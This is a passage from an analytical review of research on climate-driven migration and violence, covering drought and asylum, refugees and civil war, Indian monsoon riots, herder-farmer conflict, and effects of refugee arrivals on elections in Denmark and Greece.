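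The estimates differ widely around the average. To explore these differences, Hoffmann and colleagues regressed the estimates on features of the studies that produced them. The table shows how much the estimated effect shifts with each feature.

| Feature of the estimate | Shift in effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Hazard is a change in temperature, not in total rainfall | +0.018 |
| Hazard is erratic rainfall, not a change in total rainfall | +0.017 |
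| Hazard is a sudden disaster, not a change in total rainfall | +0.015 |
| Five- or ten-year periods instead of single years | −0.010 to −0.017 |
| Moves within a country, not moves abroad to anywhere | +0.006 |
| Moves abroad to low- and middle-income countries only | +0.063 to +0.069 |
| All countries of origin are low-income, instead of none | −0.074 |
| All are upper-middle-income, instead of none | +0.044 |
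| All depend heavily on farming, instead of none | +0.104 |
| All have had persistent conflict, instead of none | −0.022 |

Total rainfall probably has a weak effect on migration because more rain can mean a good harvest or a flood. For projections, the most important result is the smaller effect over longer periods, which is between half and four-fifths of the average effect. This is consistent with people adapting or returning, but averaging over a decade may also hide the effect of short droughts.

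The figure for low-income countries fits the models in which poor households cannot afford to leave, but where enough people depend on farming, the pressure to leave can outweigh the lack of money. *Compound impacts from droughts and structural vulnerability on human mobility* found both effects among households in Mexico. Drought made people more likely to move within the country, most of all in families with moderate wealth and in communities without irrigation.

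Hoffmann and colleagues also examined how weather affects migration. Studies that controlled for income reported effects 0.012 standard deviations smaller, and studies that controlled for conflict reported effects 0.026 standard deviations smaller. These differences would be expected if bad weather causes migration partly by making people poorer and partly by contributing to violence. The evidence is indirect, since the studies also differ in other ways.

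Most of the movement probably happens within countries, but only 12% of the pooled estimates concern internal migration. Most of those use city growth as a proxy, which misses anyone who moves from one village to another. The 1,803 estimates also reuse much of the same migration data, so they contain less information than 1,803 independent estimates would.

### Newer work

Several of the same researchers later studied internal migration. In *Drought and aridity influence internal migration worldwide* (2024), Hoffmann, Guy Abel and three colleagues used census records of moves between regions in 72 countries. They found that worsening aridity pushes people to move within their own countries, as Costa explains in *Drought Drives Movement*, written for Bocconi University in Milan. Unibo Magazine, published by the University of Bologna, reports that they expect rapidly growing cities to need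 more housing, health care and social services as a result. Co-author Raya Muttarak singled out regions that rely heavily on farming, which agrees with the pooled result.

Differences in who migrates may explain why earlier studies reached conflicting results. Hélène Benveniste, Peter Huybers and Jonathan Proctor analysed more than 125,000 cases of cross-border migration from 168 countries. According to Stanford University's *Study finds extreme weather changes who migrates, not just how many* (2025), the response to extreme weather depends strongly on characteristics such as age and education. If extreme weather makes one group more likely to leave and another less likely, the two responses can cancel out, and a regression on national totals would show almost no effect even though the weather had changed who migrated.

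In *Household mobility responses to weather extremes in Kyrgyzstan* (2026), extreme weather was generally more strongly associated with moving abroad and with staying put than with moving within the country. This differs from the usual pattern, perhaps because many Kyrgyz households already have relatives working in Russia and know how to migrate there. *Compound and heterogeneous relationships between climate extremes and global net migration* (2026) notes that the regions most exposed to climate extremes often also face armed conflict, and calls for research on how the two interact over large areas.

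Government responses to heat may also lead people to move. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling contrasting impacts of heat mitigation and adaptation policies*, examined 11,177 migration flows between US counties from 2017 to 2020. Each additional policy to limit warming, such as a measure to cut emissions, was associated with a 0.21% rise in the number of people leaving the county that adopted it. The association disappeared when they tested for an effect one or two years later, so it may not be causal. If it is, a regression that omits policy could wrongly attribute some of these moves to weather.

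All of this research depends on poor data. Gaskin and Abel (2025), in *Deep learning four decades of human migration*, point out that in 2005 Germany recorded 160,000 arrivals from Poland, while Poland recorded 12,300 departures to Germany, even though both countries have working registration systems. Much of Africa has hardly any records to compare, and Gaskin and Abel's estimates for the region, made by training a neural network on the available records, are among their least certain. Data this poor can easily hide an effect of 0.021 standard deviations or produce a false one.

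### From drought to war to asylum

The most prominent public claim about climate and migration is that drought helps to start wars, which then produce refugees. People said this about Syria in particular. Abel, Brottrager and colleagues, in *Climate, conflict and forced migration* (2019), tested whether it holds generally. They used asylum applications between 157 countries from 2006 to 2015, because people who apply for asylum are more likely than migrants in general to be fleeing violence.

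An ordinary regression would put drought and war side by side as competing causes of flight, which makes no sense if one leads to the other. Abel and colleagues used three linked equations instead:

$$c_i = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \beta_c Z_{c,i} + \varepsilon_{c,i} > 0$$

$$s_{ij} = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \gamma_s c_i + \beta_s Z_{s,ij} + \varepsilon_{s,ij} > 0$$

$$a_{ij} = \gamma_a c_i + \beta_a Z_{a,ij} + \varepsilon_{a,ij} \;\text{ where }\; s_{ij} = 1$$

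The first equation estimates whether country *i* has an armed conflict (*c*), defined as at least one battle death in a year. The second estimates whether anyone from *i* applies for asylum in country *j* at all (*s*). The third estimates the logarithm of the number of applications (*a*), if there are any. Each *Z* stands for a list of other influences. The first list includes drought, past battle deaths, the level of democracy and ethnic divisions. The second includes distance, and the third includes a shared language and the destination's wealth.

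The equations have to be linked because the conditions that lead to war can also cause migration directly. A corrupt and brutal government, for example, may cause a civil war and also drive out people who never see any fighting. If researchers ignored this, they would attribute to the war departures that the government caused. Abel and colleagues therefore allowed the unexplained parts of the equations to be correlated. They estimated the first two equations together and used the results to correct the third.

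The study measured drought with an index that compares rainfall, minus the water lost to evaporation, with what is normal for the place. Negative values mean drought, so a negative coefficient in the first equation means that drought makes conflict more likely.

| Period and sample | Effect of the index on conflict | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | −0.72 | 0.57 |
| 2007–2009 | −0.19 | 0.55 |
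| 2010–2012 | −1.24 | 0.51 |
| 2011–2015 | −1.01 | 0.52 |
| 2013–2015 | −1.45 | 0.86 |
| 2010–2012, without Western Asia | −0.77 | 0.59 |
| 2010–2012, without Northern Africa | −1.04 | 0.53 |
| 2010–2012, conflicts above 25 deaths only | −1.00 | 0.70 |

The estimated effect of drought on asylum applications is statistically significant only for 2010–2012, the years of the Arab Spring and the start of the Syrian war. In that period, a drought one standard deviation worse than usual raised the probability that a country's people applied for asylum in a given other country by about three percentage points. The result weakens when Western Asia, Northern Africa or small conflicts are excluded from the sample.

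The link from conflict to flight was much firmer and held in every period. Abel and colleagues report that conflict increased asylum applications by 95% to 146%. But the third equation uses logarithms, so their coefficients of 0.95 and 1.46 imply about 2.6 to 4.3 times as many applications.

Abel and colleagues conclude that climate drives people to seek asylum only in particular circumstances, mainly in countries going through political upheaval whose people are angry at how their governments handle a drought. Their figures are also consistent with a modest link that exists more widely. The estimate is negative in all five periods, and the one for 2013–2015 is larger than the one for the Arab Spring, though very imprecise. With roughly 40 countries in conflict in each period, there are too few data to distinguish a modest, wider link from one confined to the Arab Spring. The study shows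 that a general link should not be assumed, but it does not rule one out.

Abel and colleagues treated each period as a single snapshot and compared unusually dry countries with others. Because they did not compare each country with itself over time, their results could reflect other lasting differences between countries. They also assumed that drought affects asylum only through conflict, so their estimate of the climate effect would leave out a family ruined by drought that applied for asylum from a peaceful country.

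In a later commentary, *Recent progress and future directions for research related to migration and conflict*, Muttarak, Abel and colleagues report that a study of Colombia applied the same framework to migration within the country and found a similar relationship. This provides some support from a country that was not part of the Arab Spring.

### Heat and asylum applications in Europe

Missirian and Schlenker (2017), in *Asylum applications respond to temperature fluctuations*, directly compared asylum applications to the European Union from 103 countries between 2000 and 2014 with the temperature in each country's farming regions during the growing season. Applications were lowest when that temperature was about 20°C, which is good for crops, and rose increasingly steeply as it moved away in either direction. An unusually hot season therefore raised applications from hot countries such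 as Iraq and Pakistan. It lowered them from cooler ones such as Serbia and Peru, according to *Hotter Temperatures Will Accelerate Migration of Asylum-Seekers to Europe, Says Study* (2017), in Columbia University's State of the Planet. Rainfall made little difference. They suggested that, besides causing harvests to fail, heat might act by slowing the whole economy or making people more aggressive.

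They then applied this curve to projections from 21 climate models. With moderate emissions, the EU would receive 98,000 more asylum applications a year by the end of the century, a rise of 28%. With very high emissions, it would receive 660,000 more, a rise of 188%. The second increase would bring the total to roughly a million a year, up from an average of about 350,000 in their data but somewhat fewer than the EU received in 2015 or 2016.

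In a news report reproduced by Virginia Tech (2017), a critic objected that temperatures, civil conflict and refugee flows had all risen since 2000 for independent reasons, so a correlation proved nothing. Schlenker replied that short-term fluctuations in weather are random and that the analysis allowed for shocks common to all countries. His argument is stronger, because the design removes any trend that all countries share. But the record covers only fifteen years, and a large share of the applicants were fleeing a few wars, so a hot year that happened to coincide with one of those wars could affect the curve considerably.

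In *Climatic conditions are weak predictors of asylum migration*, Schutte, Vestby and colleagues (2021) found the same U-shaped curve in an ordinary regression covering 175 countries from 1999 to 2018. Zappala found a lopsided version in separate work on attitudes in Europe, so the pattern in past data is reasonably solid. Schutte and colleagues wanted to know whether it helps predict asylum applications that the model has not yet seen.

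The study compared models that used different kinds of information. The climate model used average temperature and unusually dry or wet growing seasons over one and three years. The economic model used conditions such as income, growth and infant mortality. A third model used violence and repression, including battle deaths and political killings, and a full model combined all of this information. Every model also included basic facts about a country, such as its population and distance from Europe. Each model was a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and can pick up interactions between causes. The study trained each model on four years of data and tested its predictions for the following year, repeating this for every year from 2003 to 2018.

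The violence model made smaller errors than any other, including the full model, and the climate model made the largest. Predicted applications began to rise once a conflict killed about 500 people a year, but barely changed with drought. Climate and economic data were mainly useful for peaceful countries, from which few people apply. The models ranked the same with longer training periods, with predictions up to eight years ahead, and when trained only on data from before the Arab Spring.

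The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because an effect can be real and still be useless for forecasting. If each extra degree raised applications from a country by a tenth, a half-degree difference from one year to the next would change them by about 5%, whereas a civil war can multiply them several times over. Temperature would therefore add little to a forecast of next year's applications, which would depend mainly on the war. But three degrees of permanent warming would raise applications by about a third.

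The teams also measured heat differently. Missirian and Schlenker used growing-season temperatures over farmland, while Schutte and colleagues used the yearly average where people live and relied on the drought index for farming. Schutte and colleagues also fitted their models to differences between countries as well as changes within them. Because the differences between countries are far larger, the effect of a slightly hotter year in one country is harder to detect.

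Differences in method don't explain everything, however. If hot weather regularly caused enough violence or poverty to send many more people to Europe, the climate model should have detected some of that effect, because it included no violence or income data that could account for it instead. Schutte and colleagues make this point, and it is a good reason to doubt that the short-run effect is large. They also accept that their test cannot rule out serious effects later in the century.

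The 28% and 188% figures therefore depend on more than a real effect from 2000 to 2014. Like other projections from regressions, they extend a past relationship to a changed world, including temperatures hotter than those countries have yet experienced. They also leave out changes in European border policy, which can affect applications far more than weather does. An agreement between the EU and Turkey helped to reduce applications after 2016, and border closures during the pandemic reduced them by a third in 2020.

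### How far people go

Nobody has measured what share of climate-linked movement crosses a border, and the asylum studies cannot show it because they count only people who crossed one. Hoffmann and colleagues found the largest effects on moves abroad in studies limited to low- and middle-income destinations, which are nearby for most migrants from poor countries. *Climate change and population*, a 2024 demographic review, also concludes that climate typically has a larger effect over short distances.

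Asylum applications show the same tendency. In a companion paper, *Asylum Applications and Migration Flows*, Missirian and Schlenker (2017) found that countries outside the EU and the OECD receive almost all their applications from neighbours that share a land border with them. Asylum seekers make up only about a tenth of migrants to OECD countries.

Displacement by war gives a rough idea of how many displaced people cross a border. Gaskin and Abel estimate that about 270,000 people born in Nigeria moved to Chad, Niger and Cameroon between 2009 and 2019, while the Boko Haram insurgency displaced about 2.4 million people inside Nigeria. So roughly one in ten crossed a border, and most of those went to neighbouring countries. People who flee drought have weaker claims to asylum than people who flee massacres, so a smaller share of them probably crosses. The *African Shifts* projections imply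 about one in a hundred, though that figure is shaky. For most poor countries, a share between one in a hundred and one in ten is a fair guess. The share that reaches another continent must be smaller still, except where an established route already leads abroad, as in Kyrgyzstan.

People who migrate long distances mostly move for higher wages, even to hotter places. Gaskin and Abel estimate that 1.3 million people a year have moved from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh to Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates since 2010. *World's human migration patterns in 2000–2019 unveiled by high-resolution data* found that many of the places gaining people were both dry and highly developed, and that migration was more closely associated with development than with aridity. Few of the people whose moves these studies can trace to a climate hazard will reach Europe or North America unless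 war drives them there. The size of climate's effect on migration to those continents therefore depends mainly on how much drought contributes to conflict, a link that Abel and colleagues could establish for only three years.

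## Statistical studies of violence in places that receive migrants

Violence could follow migrants' arrival even when they travel only a short distance. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, and these lead to different predictions about where violence will break out and who will commit it.

### How arrivals could lead to violence

The simplest explanation is competition. Newcomers need land, water, work and housing, and residents may fight to keep what they have. If competition is the main cause, violence should rise with the number of arrivals relative to the local population. It should be worst where land is scarce, ownership is unclear or many residents have no work. Most of it should be riots and clashes over land, because disputes over local resources rarely lead to rebellion. Aid that pays for more wells and clinics should reduce it.

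Arrivals can also change the ethnic balance. A group that holds power with a narrow majority may fear losing it, and a minority may gain allies. The migrants' identity should therefore matter more than their number. Ten thousand people from a rival group could lead to more conflict than a hundred thousand who share the residents' language and religion. Migration within a country should usually be less likely to cause violence than migration across a border, though in a country as varied as India, people who move to another state may not share the residents' language.

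Refugees from a war may spread it to the country that receives them. Fighters can hide among civilians and use camps to recruit and to smuggle weapons, and exiles can spread the ideas behind a rebellion. This would produce organised armed conflict, mostly near the border, and only where the newcomers had fled a war. Farmers who leave because their crops failed do not bring armed groups with them. So if refugees spread civil war in this way, the evidence about them applies to climate migration only where drought has first contributed to a war.

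Residents may also make unprovoked attacks. Most of the victims would then probably be migrants, especially those in small groups with little protection. Politicians can encourage such attacks for their own ends, so the violence may follow elections and security scares more closely than the arrival of migrants.

The host state may also use force, by evicting squatters, closing camps or breaking up protests. Repression is likely to be worst under governments that already rely on it, and it can create a new conflict if peaceful migrants take up arms in response.

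A rise in violence after an influx would fit all these explanations. Many studies record only the number of incidents, so they cannot tell the explanations apart.

### Thirty-eight environmental migrations

*Climate change-induced migration and violent conflict* (Reuveny, 2007), an early study, looked for patterns in 38 migrations from the 1930s onwards in which drought, land degradation, floods or similar problems helped to push people out. Reuveny found conflict in the receiving area in 19 of them, counting beatings as well as wars. Nine of the 19 involved an insurgency, armed fighting between communities, border skirmishes or worse, and three of those were full wars. He thought violence was most likely where several pressures coincided in a poor, already unstable place that depended on its land. He argued that the same pressures operate in ordinary migration, but that climate change could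 bring more people more quickly.

Judging by the destinations Reuveny lists, nine of the 23 migrations that stayed within one country led to conflict, compared with ten of the 15 that crossed a border at least in part. He suggests that internal migration leads to conflict less often because the migrants more often share the residents' ethnicity and religion. Two of his cases from Bangladesh, where much the same hazards pushed people out, support this. Rural people who moved to the country's cities from the 1970s to the 1990s met no significant conflict. Over the same decades, about 600,000 people moved to the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where the government offered incentives to settle and most residents belonged to other ethnic groups, and an insurgency followed.

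Reuveny's cases do not show that half of environmental migrations lead to conflict, because he included every case for which he found data, and researchers write more about migrations that end in violence. For four of the violent cases and none of the peaceful ones, he cites work by Thomas Homer-Dixon, a political scientist known for arguing that environmental scarcity causes violence. He also had no comparison group of similar places that received no migrants.

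The order of events is a further problem in two of the three full wars. Reuveny's table lists Rwanda's civil war and the Ogaden War between Ethiopia and Somalia each as both a cause and a result of migration. The third is the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras.

Reuveny's broad definition groups very different events together. In the 1930s, Californians beat migrants from the drought-stricken Great Plains and burned their shacks, and police tried to keep the migrants out of the state. Reuveny gives this the same "medium" rating as clashes between squatters and landowners in the Brazilian Amazon, and neither came close to threatening a government.

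### Refugees and civil war, by country

A country whose neighbour is at war is more likely to have a civil war of its own. *Refugees and the Spread of Civil War* (Salehyan and Gleditsch, 2006) tested whether refugees help to explain this. It used data on countries since the middle of the twentieth century and found that hosting refugees from neighbouring countries raised the probability of violence.

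They offered three of the explanations above: refugee movements can carry arms, fighters and ideas across a border, alter the ethnic balance and increase economic competition. They also stressed that the vast majority of refugees never take part in violence. All three explanations predict more civil wars in host countries, so national data of this kind cannot show which is right.

A new civil conflict begins in only a few per cent of country-years, so even if hosting refugees doubled the risk, more than nine in ten host countries would have no new conflict in a given year.

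### Refugees and civil war, by province

Zhou and Shaver (2021), in *Reexamining the Effect of Refugees on Civil Conflict*, compared provinces instead of countries. UNHCR gave them the locations of refugee camps and informal settlements worldwide, 1,460 of which were open at some point between 1990 and 2018. They matched these to records of fighting in 999 provinces in the 70 countries that had hosted at least one site.

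They then compared provinces with and without refugees, allowing for population, income, terrain, distance from the border and the capital, and violence in the previous year and in neighbouring provinces. They also allowed for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in the same year.

Zhou and Shaver checked whether refugees had simply settled in calmer provinces. They found that provinces that later hosted refugees had been neither more nor less violent beforehand than otherwise similar provinces.

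The table shows how each measure of conflict changed when a province hosted refugees, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where they matter.

| Measure of conflict | Province hosts refugees | Province is the only one in its country to host refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new conflict starts in a year | −1.4 points (−2.7 to −0.1) | −5.0 points (−7.1 to −2.8) |
| Chance that a province is in conflict | No clear change | −6.3 points (−9.6 to −3.1) |
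| Violent events in a year | No clear change | −1.4 (−2.5 to −0.4) |
| Battle deaths | No clear change | About 13% fewer (3% to 22%) |

Provinces without refugees had about a 7% chance of a new conflict each year in the first comparison and about a 9% chance in the second. In the second, hosting refugees was associated with a fall of more than half in that chance. None of the measures changed where several provinces in a country hosted refugees. The declines appeared only once a refugee community had been in place for more than a year. They were clearer for formal camps than for informal settlements, and for provinces far from the border than for those near it.

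Zhou and Shaver believe that aid explains the declines. When refugees gather in one place, governments and aid agencies build roads, clinics and power lines there, local people benefit, and the state extends its reach into a neglected region. Officials at UNHCR, which has an obvious interest in this account, gave them examples. In the early 2000s, for instance, local people protested at talk of closing the Kakuma camp in northern Kenya because they depended on it for jobs and trade.

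The statistical support for development as the explanation is thin. Zhou and Shaver measured development by the brightness of a province at night, seen from satellites, on a scale from 0 to 100. Hosting refugees in a single province raised its brightness by 0.1. In Kenya in 2012, Nairobi scored 22.7 and the remote North Eastern province 6.1, so a change of 0.1 seems far too small to halve the risk of conflict. Another possible explanation is that a country sends all its refugees to one province when the inflow is manageable and its government is firmly in control. The check on future host provinces tests only for differences between places, so it would not detect whether refugees arrived in calmer years.

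The finding of no increase is better established than the declines. It held when Zhou and Shaver dropped one country or region at a time, looked five years ahead, and switched to a different map of conflict zones. But it is an average, and some regions differed. Hosting refugees was associated with more battle deaths in Southern Asia, which in their data runs from Iran to Bangladesh, and with fewer in Western Asia, which includes Turkey and Jordan. Zhou and Shaver tested many regions and outcomes, so one or two such results could be due to chance. The South Asian result still deserves attention because there are nuclear weapons in the region.

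### Why the two studies disagree

Whether a study finds a link between refugees and civil war probably depends most on the period it covers. When Zhou and Shaver extended Salehyan and Gleditsch's data to more recent decades, the link disappeared. They do not know why, but one possible explanation is the end of the Cold War. In the 1980s the United States and its allies armed Afghan rebels based among the refugees in Pakistan. After 1990, fewer exile armies had a superpower's support.

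The choice of geographical unit can also bias the results. In a national study, a rebellion in the north of a country counts as evidence that refugees in the south cause violence. A provincial study would miss the effect of refugees supplying weapons to a rebellion three provinces away. Zhou and Shaver's adjustment for violence in neighbouring provinces could make this worse by removing part of the effect if refugees had caused fighting on both sides of a provincial boundary.

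The studies also cover different groups of refugees. Salehyan and Gleditsch looked at people from neighbouring countries, who are the most likely to have ethnic kin among the residents or links to a nearby war. Zhou and Shaver's main data show only whether a province had a visible refugee community, not its size or nationality, and leave out refugees scattered through cities. For African countries from 2010 to 2015, they also had population figures, and violence there did not rise with the number of refugees or with their number relative to the residents, contrary to what simple competition would predict.

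The location of camps complicates both comparisons. Many are close to the war the refugees fled, in poor border districts that the government barely controls, so refugee sites and violence are often found in the same places.

Zhou and Shaver's work is the better guide to how hosting refugees now affects the risk of civil war, but it is less informative about riots and brawls, which their data mostly miss. Climate migrants are much less likely than refugees to bring weapons or commanders, which lowers the risk of violence. But they are also much less likely to attract the aid that Zhou and Shaver credit with keeping the peace, because no agency has a mandate to house and feed a farmer who moves to a slum after a drought.

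People displaced inside their own countries, who are closer to the typical climate migrant than refugees are, appear in Zhou and Shaver's analysis only as a control variable. The estimates for them are too imprecise to support any conclusion, and most of these people had fled war rather than climate hazards.

### Bad monsoons and riots in India

A better test would use migrants who moved because of the weather. Such a test is possible in India, where people often resent fellow citizens from other states. Bhavnani and Lacina's *The Backlash Against Internal Migration* cites Mumbai and Assam as prominent examples. Scholars call this "sons of the soil" conflict, after residents who see themselves as the rightful owners of a region's land and jobs. The political scientist Myron Weiner argued in the 1970s that migration is destabilising when many of these residents are unemployed.

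*The Effects of Weather-Induced Migration on Sons of the Soil Riots* (Bhavnani and Lacina, 2015) covers 26 Indian states and territories between 1982 and 2000. There is some evidence that migrants avoid violent places. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (Renninger, Marin and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer people moved between two African countries when the roads connecting them had seen more violence.

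Bhavnani and Lacina therefore used bad weather in *other* states to predict how many migrants each state would receive:

$$Z_i = \ln \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{R_j \, P_j}{d_{ij}}$$

*R* measures abnormal monsoon rainfall in state *j*, *P* is that state's population, and *d* is its distance from the receiving state *i*. The index *Z* is high when populous states nearby have abnormal monsoon rainfall. Conditions in West Bengal do not cause a failed monsoon in Bihar, so if riots in West Bengal rise after one, migration is a likely reason.

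The first stage of the analysis estimated how much male migration followed from *Z*, and the link was strong. The second stage related riots only to that predicted part of migration. A 1% increase in male migrants raised riots by about 0.55% (standard error 0.20), so doubling the number of male migrants would raise riots by roughly 46%. An ordinary regression gave a smaller effect, 0.30%, which could be because migrants avoid states with more riots or because the migration records contain errors.

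The results did not clearly support Weiner's prediction that migration would have a larger effect where more residents were unemployed, although the estimate was imprecise. Political alignment made a bigger difference. A 1% increase in migrants raised riots by 0.62% where the state government was not aligned with the central government, and by about 0.22% where it was. Bhavnani and Lacina argue that residents of aligned states have easier ways than rioting to satisfy nativists and keep migrants out. Aligned states received about 30% fewer male migrants, which fits this explanation.

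The main weakness of the method is that a bad monsoon in a neighbouring state could cause riots without anyone moving, for example by raising the price of rice. Bhavnani and Lacina tried to rule this out by controlling for each state's own rainfall, its income and its imports from the rest of India, but they could not control for everything. Even so, this is the strongest statistical evidence that weather-driven migration leads to violence in the places that receive migrants.

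The violence was mostly on a small scale. Indian law counts violence by an assembly of as few as five people as rioting, and a typical state recorded about a thousand riots a year. India's central government can dismiss a state's government and rule the state directly, and it began doing so in about one in ten of the state-years that Bhavnani and Lacina examined between 1971 and 2000. It was not detectably more likely to do so after a year with more riots. The estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect, but it provides no evidence that riots over migration regularly led to the collapse of state governments.

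### Floods

IDMC counts far more people displaced by floods than by drought, but displacement by floods seems to cause less violence. Most of the evidence comes from two studies described in *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025), a review for the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation. Ramesh Ghimire and colleagues compared countries over some 25 years and found that displacement by floods tended to make existing conflicts worse but not to start new ones. Kristina Petrova studied Bangladesh and found no increase in protests in the regions that received migrants.

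The first result fits the idea of a threat multiplier, but displaced people may not be the reason. A large flood also washes out roads, drains public funds and ties up soldiers in rescue work, and rebels can take advantage of this even if no one is displaced.

Floods may cause little violence in receiving areas because most displaced people soon go home and so don't compete for land. If people permanently lose their land to the sea or a river, they will have to stay where they moved, and these findings may not apply.

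### Herders and farmers

In the dry belt south of the Sahara, many herders graze their cattle on northern pastures during the rains, then take them south to farmland after the harvest, where the animals eat the stubble and manure the fields. This benefits both herders and farmers as long as the herds arrive after the harvest. If the rains fail in the north, herders have to move south early, and their cattle eat crops that are still growing.

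In *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change, and Conflict in Africa* (2024), Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn tested whether drought causes violence by pushing herders onto farmland. They combined old ethnographic maps of where herding and farming peoples traditionally lived with local records of rainfall and conflict from 1989 to 2018. Low rainfall in a herding group's territory led to more conflict in the neighbouring territory. The violence occurred mainly in farming areas and during the wet season, when crops are in the ground, and not in the dry season, when farmers expect herders.

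This is unusually good evidence for competition. The timing and location of the fighting are hard to explain otherwise, because ethnic rivalry and the flow of weapons do not follow the farming calendar. As in the Indian study, the fighting also broke out away from the drought, so ruined local harvests alone cannot have caused it.

Eberle and colleagues (2020), whose work Koubi also reports, found that a 1°C rise in temperature increased the likelihood of conflict by 54% in areas where farmers and herders live side by side, compared with 17% elsewhere. These figures are larger than most in this field, but they measure the effect of heat where the fighting happens, so they do not isolate the effect of herders arriving.

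Scarcity does not explain all violence among herders. Koubi cites research in which cattle raids and attacks on civilians were more common in wetter periods, when animals are healthy and worth stealing, rain washes away the raiders' tracks, and tall vegetation hides the raiders. Drought may therefore lead herders to fight more with farmers but less with one another.

Groundswell's projections omit seasonal moves, so they leave out the migrants for whom the statistical link between weather and killing is perhaps clearest. This group is comparatively small, but a few hundred herders who arrive a month early can cause more bloodshed than a hundred thousand villagers who move to a city over ten years.

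### Who attacks whom

Public debate usually treats migrants as the source of danger, and some do pose a danger. According to research cited by Zhou and Shaver, rebel recruiters target refugees who feel economically deprived. Armed exiles from Rwanda also helped bring war to eastern Congo in 1996.

More often, though, refugees are the victims. Onoma (2013) found that residents of Guinea, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo attacked refugees at the urging of governments with political motives. Using data from many countries, Savun and Gineste (2019) found that refugees were more likely to suffer violence after terrorist attacks and other security crises, when governments looked for scapegoats. Zhou and Shaver, who report both studies, found something similar in their African data. Violence rose where refugees made up less than 5% of the local population, but not where they made up more.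 They suggest that small groups are easier to victimise and attract too little aid to benefit their hosts.

A study can find that refugees "increase violence" even when the refugees are those being killed. It is doubtful that such attacks threaten the host country's stability, since a government that incites a mob against foreigners may strengthen its own position.

Migrants in cities are more likely to protest than to fight. Koubi, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Environmental migrants and social-movement participation* that people forced to leave by climate events are more likely than other migrants to join social movements. Their evidence comes from Kenya, where migrants who had lived through both droughts and floods were more willing to join protests for migrants' rights, some of which could turn violent. Other surveys that Koubi reviews found that migrants who had endured long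 droughts reported more discrimination and conflict in their new cities. This did not generally increase their support for violence, except among short-term migrants who had experienced violence themselves.

### Where violence is most likely

Of the conditions linked to violence in more than one study, the clearest is a lack of political influence, though the group that lacks it differs. In India, riots rose most where the residents had no allies in the central government. In Africa, McGuirk and Nunn found that drought caused less conflict where the herders had more power in national government. In both cases, people who could settle a dispute through politics were less likely to use force.

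Weak states are the next most common condition. In the mid-1990s, refugees from Rwanda, Burundi and the Congo raised the population of western Tanzania by more than half. Tanzania's government expanded its presence in the region, and no civil war broke out. The Congolese state, by contrast, was collapsing when Rwanda's exiles arrived. Many of the places in Reuveny's violent cases also had civil strife, unclear land rights or both. Koubi's review finds that climate shocks in general are more likely to lead to conflict where institutions are weak and some ethnic or religious groups are excluded.

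The evidence on aid is mixed. Zhou and Shaver credit it with keeping refugee-hosting provinces calm, but McGuirk and Nunn found that development projects did little to reduce fighting between herders and farmers. Perhaps aid helps when clinics are overcrowded but not when herders' cattle enter unharvested fields. Settling that kind of dispute takes someone with the authority to decide who may use the land and when, which is hard for outsiders to provide.

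## Natural experiments on elections and government policy in receiving countries

In India and the Sahel, violence over migration was worst where people lacked a political way to settle the dispute. Residents of wealthy democracies can vote, their police forces are large enough to contain a riot, and there are few armed groups for angry people to join. German police recorded about a thousand attacks on accommodation for asylum seekers in 2015, but the state was never in danger. People who fear that migration will destabilise Europe or North America therefore worry mostly about elections.

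In this argument, the sequence of events begins when migrants arrive, or when voters expect them to. Scenes of disorder at a border persuade some voters that the government has lost control, whether or not migration figures support that belief. *Expected Asylum Seekers and Far-Right Voting* (Adema, 2025) cites a 2025 British survey in which many people believed that net migration was rising when it was falling. Some of these voters switch to a party that promises to keep migrants out. That party then enters government, or larger parties copy its policies to win the voters back. A government elected on such promises may damage democratic institutions, for example by defying judges who block deportations or by taking over critical newspapers.

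Researchers have studied intensively how migrant arrivals affect votes, but have hardly studied whether those votes lead to damaged institutions. The best studies of the effect on votes are natural experiments.

### Denmark's dispersal policy

From 1986 to 1998 the Danish authorities spread refugees across all 275 of the country's municipalities, roughly in proportion to population. The municipalities had no say in when refugees came, how many came or who they were. *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes* (Dustmann, Vasiljeva and Damm, 2019) compares the change in each municipality's vote between elections with the number of refugees it received in between. Past election results did not predict the allocations, which is consistent with the policy having assigned refugees effectively at random.

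In all but the largest 5% of municipalities, each additional percentage point of refugees in the population raised the vote for anti-immigration parties by 1.34 points in parliamentary elections and 2.32 points in municipal ones. These effects are large, since the parties averaged only 7.6% and 5.6% of the vote. In the median municipality, which had 9,730 residents, one percentage point was about 97 refugees. If two in three residents voted, the parties gained nearly one vote per refugee in parliamentary elections. Part of the municipal effect may have arisen because the parties were more likely to run candidates where refugees had gone.

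The reaction was stronger in places with more crime, more affluent residents or more existing immigrants. It was weaker where more people paid the voluntary church tax, which Dustmann and colleagues treat as a sign of altruism. In the largest municipalities, refugees either had no effect on the anti-immigration vote or reduced it, and differences in characteristics such as crime and wealth could not explain the contrast with other municipalities. The kind of contact might explain it, since city residents more often had immigrants as friends or colleagues, while people elsewhere more often had refugees living nearby whom they had not chosen to meet.

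### The Greek islands in 2015

About 1.3 million people sought asylum in Europe in 2015, and more than 850,000 of them landed on Greek islands in the Aegean. Which island they reached depended largely on how far it was from the Turkish coast. Between May and September, more than 200,000 people passed through Lesvos, which has about 80,000 residents. Nobody landed on Lemnos, which is in the same administrative district but a few miles further from Turkey. Greece happened to hold elections in January, before the arrivals, and again on 20 September.

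*Waking Up the Golden Dawn* (Dinas, Matakos and colleagues, 2019) compares the change in the vote for Golden Dawn, a neo-fascist party, on islands that received refugees with the change on islands that did not. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the vote would otherwise have moved in parallel on the two groups of islands, as it had in earlier elections. Golden Dawn gained 2.1 percentage points more on the exposed islands (standard error 0.35), where it would otherwise have had roughly 4.5%. It took votes mainly from the centre-right New Democracy party and also mobilised people who had not voted before. People registered on the exposed islands but living on the mainland barely changed their votes, which suggests that seeing the arrivals caused the shift.

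Dinas and colleagues call the effect modest, and it was, given that the exposed islands had received more than two refugees per resident within a few months, during a financial crisis. Most of the refugees left within 48 hours, so they did not compete with islanders for jobs, housing or school places.

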